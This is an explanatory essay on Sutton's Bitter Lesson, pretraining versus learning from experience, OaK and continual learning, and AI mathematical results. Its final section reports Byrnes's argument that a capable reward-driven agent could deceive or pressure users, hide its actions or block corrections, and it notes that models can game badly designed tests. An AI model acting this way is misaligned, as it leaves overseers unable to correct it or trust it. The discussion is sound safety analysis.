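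Huang then raised self-driving cars. As she understood it, many newer companies train their systems mainly in simulation and then adapt them to real roads, which has worked very well. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators. He was sure they had gone through several rounds of finding differences between the simulation and the road and correcting them by hand. He would prefer an agent to learn its own simulator from experience, so that it could correct errors itself. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen when the car drives on real roads.

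Huang's example is good evidence against calling synthetic data a mistake in general. Javed accepts that simulation can work but objects to the human labor it requires, which is a better objection. A company with one valuable task, such as driving, may find the engineers worth paying for, but the approach looks much less attractive for a system meant to learn thousands of different tasks.

In the slides that accompany her article, Rogers says that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a task, such as what a summary looks like, but that the facts must keep coming from people. The second claim seems too strong for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check generated answers and keep only the correct ones. A funder can tell the cases apart with Javed's vacation question, which asks how long a project would keep improving if its staff went away.

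### Starting from human knowledge

Patel repeatedly asked why, even if experience matters most in the end, researchers shouldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton answered that in every case of the Bitter Lesson, researchers could have started with human knowledge and then scaled up. He saw nothing wrong with this in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He suspected, as he had in the essay, that researchers get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

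"Always" is too strong. Patel points out in his reflection that AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman. Its successor did better without them, but also used much more computation. Patel concludes that at a large enough scale human data stops helping much, which is different from doing harm. He borrows Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but Patel argues that no civilization could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels.

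A human starting point helps because reinforcement learning needs some early successes. If imitation first raises a system's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, the system will need about a hundred attempts to earn a reward instead of about a million. Patel says that nobody yet knows how to reach Olympiad-level mathematics by reinforcement learning without this head start.

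He goes further and calls imitation a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a network gives the correct next token a probability p, picks a token at random according to its probabilities, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Its expected reward is p. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise p, while pretraining adjusts them to raise log p, and

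slope of p = p × slope of log p

so on average both push the weights in the same direction, but the push from reinforcement learning is weaker by a factor of p. When p is one in ten thousand, it is ten thousand times weaker. Pretraining is more efficient because it reveals the right answer every time. One difference remains, and it is the one Sutton cares about. A guess in pretraining has no effect on the text that follows, whereas an agent's action changes what it encounters next.

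Karpathy defends the head start that pretraining gives language models by comparing it with evolution. A baby zebra can run within a few dozen minutes of birth because evolution has already given its brain a powerful starting point. It could not do so if it began by moving its muscles at random. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on data from the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He agrees with Sutton that language models fall short of the Bitter Lesson as an ideal, but considers them "practically" in line with it, at least compared with most of what came before. He puts the chance that he is wrong in the double digits.

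The comparison is imperfect. In a later conversation with Karpathy, which Mowshowitz summarizes, Patel noted that evolution has to fit everything into about three gigabytes of DNA. He took this to mean that evolution passes on a way of learning more than it passes on knowledge. Mowshowitz replied that it clearly passes on some knowledge too, or at least the seeds of it.

Trask estimates that relearning what evolution found could take more than 10^50 operations, counting the neural activity of every organism that contributed, compared with about 10^26 for current models. At Sutton's rate of one doubling every eighteen months, computation would take about 120 years to grow that much. Trask's estimate is a fair warning about blind search, but Sutton wants researchers to design the learning algorithm themselves rather than repeat evolution, and nobody knows how much computation a well-designed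 one would need.

Sutton and Patel also argued over whether children learn by imitation. Patel said that children copy the sounds their parents make, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people in the Arctic could never work out how to hunt and prepare a seal without copying their elders. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called such learning a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that humans share with squirrels. He denied that any animal learns by supervised learning, because no one shows it which muscles to move. A child can hear the word "Paris", but must discover alone how to say it. Karpathy agrees that animals don't learn by supervised learning in this strict sense, since they watch demonstrations but nobody controls their movements. Sutton and Patel were therefore partly using "imitation" to mean different things. How animals learn matters less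 for engineering than either suggested, because a machine might learn well by a method that no animal uses.

By 2026 the dispute over the starting point had narrowed. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and Javed said developers can do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton's worry about lock-in remains. Javed expects any new approach to perform worse than language models at first, and he thinks the big labs are too committed to their products to accept that. Karpathy, who defends the labs' approach, also suspects they put too much effort into refining what they have and too little into looking for something better. Patel still expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then to build successors that work much as Sutton proposes.

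## What results show about learning from human data and from experience

A system that learns from experience can start as a pretrained model or as an untrained network. Researchers have compared the two by removing human examples from a system's training. The results differ widely, mostly because systems without those examples first succeed much more easily in some tasks than in others.

### Three experiments without human examples

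AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), is the clearest success for learning from experience. The program began with random moves and played only against itself. Its neural network guided a search at each position, then learned to predict the move the search selected and the eventual winner. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

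The team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for forty days and beat the program AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain the whole gap.

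AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, gave the opposite result. Players gather resources and build armies while seeing only part of the map, and the program had roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained it to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players, and reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%. Human games remained important during reinforcement learning, because the program lost reward for drifting too far from its imitation of people and gained reward for following strategies taken from their games.

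To see how much the human data mattered, the team ran smaller tests on one map with one pairing of armies, training each version for ten billion steps. The version without human data was by far the weakest. Because every version got the same amount of training, this doesn't rule out experience alone working eventually, but starting that way would clearly have taken a lot of computation.

Both results are old, and both come from games that a computer can simulate perfectly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is closer to the choice that language model developers face today. They often show a model worked solutions before rewarding it for correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that step for R1-Zero, as it reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It gave the model math and programming problems, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The model's score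 on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

However, the model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining. This mattered because its later training depended on it sometimes answering correctly. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, say sixteen, and the algorithm made the better-than-average ones more likely. If all sixteen were wrong, the algorithm had no better answer to reinforce. If every problem were equally hard, about 93% of groups would contain a correct answer at a success rate of 15.6%, but only about one group in 60,000 would at a success rate of one in a million.

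DeepSeek also found that learning from experience works less well for small models. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the competition. Another copy of that model, trained to imitate answers from the finished DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.6%. Imitating a stronger system is therefore a good choice for a team with a modest budget, provided someone has already built one.

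In Go, even two players making random moves produce a winner, so a beginner gets useful feedback from the first game. A random StarCraft player also wins or loses, but is very unlikely to find a good strategy that takes thousands of coordinated actions. A network that produces random tokens would almost never write a correct solution to a competition problem. A funder can cheaply check how often an untrained system succeeds by having it attempt the task. If it almost never succeeds, human examples are probably worth using, at least to begin with. Starting without them is more attractive when early success is common and the system can practice millions of times at little cost.

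### What discovery requires

None of this establishes whether a system that starts from human data can go far beyond it. Sutton took up that question in a 2026 talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning that a system must produce different ideas, test them and keep the ones that work. Evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning all do this.

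Sutton thinks that ordinary generative models, trained to produce outputs like their examples, can produce variations but can't test whether they are any good, so valuable ideas are lost along with bad ones. He limits the criticism to models that don't evaluate their output while in use. He exempts AlphaGo, AlphaZero, the mathematics system AlphaProof, the racing program GT Sophy and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because each has some way to test what it produces.

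He also exempts AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. This exemption fits his account less well, because AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that people had determined by experiment. It estimates how reliable each prediction is, but it learned to do that from examples too.

Of the systems Sutton exempts from his criticism, Claude Code matters most to this debate because it runs on a language model first trained on human text. He counts it among systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", so his criticism in this talk is much narrower than the view that language models are a dead end.

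### AI's mathematical results in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim because a computer can completely check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It states that all the zeros that determine how prime numbers are distributed lie on a single line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

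Claude's method closely matched Sutton's three steps. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked it to attempt the whole hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. After Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Once they had a result, some looked for counterexamples and others proved it again from scratch. Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement, but the proof combined ideas from several earlier papers by mathematicians.

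A month later OpenAI solved another famous problem. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to OpenAI's account of the method, the search took about 88 hours, and the formal proof and checking took another 17 (reported in Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). OpenAI started the search after hearing rumors that someone had solved two problems of this rank. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic for almost a year, complained that information about their work had reached OpenAI before its first prompt. Even a rumor helps a search, because it suggests that a solution exists.

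On 6 October OpenAI released results on hundreds more open problems. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, 63% of them full solutions.

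This batch is harder for Sutton to explain by pointing to an outside checker, because only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The rest depended on a person or a model judging an ordinary written argument. In the four days to 10 October, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others. That is a short time, but so few withdrawals suggest that evaluation can work reasonably well in mathematics even without a formal proof. Copies of Claude had also refereed one another in August, so a generative model can supply part of the evaluation itself when someone sets it up to do so.

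The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, when Alpöge, who had worked on it with Claude, released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof.

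Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge described the method. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In one crucial step, it proposed how long a chain of mathematical transformations should be. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* comments that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, likewise contrasts the months of expert guidance here with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results.

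These results support Sutton's claim that discovery needs evaluation. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's description read as if an insane person had written it, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Without that formalization, which a computer can check, mathematicians might have dismissed a major result as nonsense.

But the results rule out the broader claim that systems built on human text can't discover important things. They also show that selective retention doesn't have to happen in a model's weights. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with his own proof on 16 November. One company's system could build on another's useful result because it was written down. Sutton wants agents that change their own weights as they learn. That might still be faster or reach further, but progress in mathematics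 has not required it so far.

The mathematical results are therefore a strong reason to start from a pretrained model when a project has a fast, reliable way to check answers. They are much weaker evidence for doing so in a field such as economics, where a new theory may take years to test.

### Sutton's alternative

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, set out a broader program in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They propose agents that learn from one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. The agents would act through computers or machines as well as text, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Their rewards would come from measurable outcomes in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer.

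Learning from experience can start with human data. AlphaProof, one of the paper's main examples, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

Sutton's own design, OaK, goes further and starts without specialist knowledge. The name stands for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, describes a system in which every part keeps learning and builds increasingly abstract concepts in a repeating cycle of five steps. An invented example of a household robot shows how they fit together:

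1. **Construct a feature.** The robot learns to recognize some recurring aspect of its situation, such as being next to its charger.
2. **Pose a subtask.** It sets itself the problem of bringing that situation about.
3. **Learn an option.** An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here it is a reliable way to reach the charger from anywhere in the house.
4. **Learn a model of the option.** The robot learns to predict what will happen if it uses the option, including how long the trip takes and how much power it uses.
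5. **Plan with the model.** It can now treat "go to the charger" as a single move when it plans its day, without working out every turn of its wheels.

The option and its model then provide material for new features, and the cycle starts again. No one tells the robot that chargers matter, which is how OaK tries to follow the Bitter Lesson. But the robot could construct an endless number of features, most of them useless, so it needs a good way to decide which are worth the effort.

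OaK also gives each weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in each update. The system adjusts these step sizes by checking whether its changes improve later predictions. In principle, weights that hold settled knowledge could then change very little while others adapt quickly.

### Can a network keep learning?

All five steps depend on networks that can keep learning for years, and today's networks do this badly. They can forget what they learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting) and gradually lose the ability to learn anything new (loss of plasticity).

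Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, studied this loss in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). In one experiment, they gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. With standard training, the network became worse at learning new tasks, even though they were no harder than the earlier ones. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves.

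Their remedy is called continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how each weight should change. The new version adds a small amount of replacement:

- The algorithm tracks how useful each unit in the network is, based on how active the unit is and how strongly it affects the next layer.
- At a very low rate, it resets the least useful units to fresh random values.
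- A new unit starts with no effect on the network's output, and the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful.

This method uses variation and selective retention inside the network. The network kept learning well over thousands of tasks with it. The method also helped a simulated four-legged robot keep walking as the friction of the ground changed.

These experiments are good evidence that loss of plasticity is treatable, at least in small networks. They provide less support for Sutton's claim, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The image experiment measured how well the network learned each new task, not how much it remembered of the old ones. Resetting units that seem useless now could even erase something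 the network will need later. A convincing test would measure both learning and remembering in a large model over a long period of use.

### Where the alternative stands

The Tech reported that Sutton spent an hour at MIT in May 2026 explaining OaK, his design for superintelligence. He had no large-scale example of it at that point. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that in July he and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab. They want to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas.

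In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had left to start his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. By September, the company was hiring heavily, including from DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026).

Neither company appears to have published a major result yet, which is only weak evidence against them because both are very young. But anyone who backs their approach today is relying on the argument for it, the founders' records and some small experiments, while the rival approach has already produced proofs of famous theorems. The catch-up calculation is of little use here because nobody has measured how OaK's performance changes with computation. A sensible early milestone would be a single agent that learns a long series of varied tasks, keeps its old skills, and improves when given more computation.

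### The choice of reward

Even if the approach works, someone has to decide what the agents should be rewarded for. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made this objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He shares Sutton's view that reinforcement learning is central to more powerful AI, and is not defending language models. He thinks the central role of reinforcement learning makes the lack of an account of what to reward more serious.

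Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a second network would turn it into a reward by combining signals like heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would then correct the reward over time. If a system started making too many paperclips, for instance, people would show concern and the reward would change before the system used up the Earth's resources.

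Byrnes argues that this fails once the system is capable enough to plan around its users. A system rewarded when people seem satisfied can get more reward by deceiving or pressuring them than by helping them. If it expects a correction that would keep it from its current goal, it has a reason to hide what it is doing or prevent the correction. People usually respond better to correction, but they have social instincts such as sympathy and a wish for approval. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write a reward that would produce something similar in a machine.

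The plan to correct rewards along the way is reasonable for weak systems, whose mistakes are easy to see and reverse, but much less reassuring for the superintelligence that Sutton hopes to build. Language models share this problem, since developers also train them with rewards and they can learn to exploit a badly designed test. But a language model at least starts from examples of how people behave, while an agent that learns everything from experience has only its reward and its surroundings to shape its goals.

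Silver and Sutton don't seem to have answered Byrnes directly, but Sutton's later statements suggest that he sees the matter differently. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) rejects centralized control based on fear and calls for decentralized cooperation, among AI systems as among people. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because whether an agent cooperates depends partly on what it wants, and in Sutton's design that comes from the reward.
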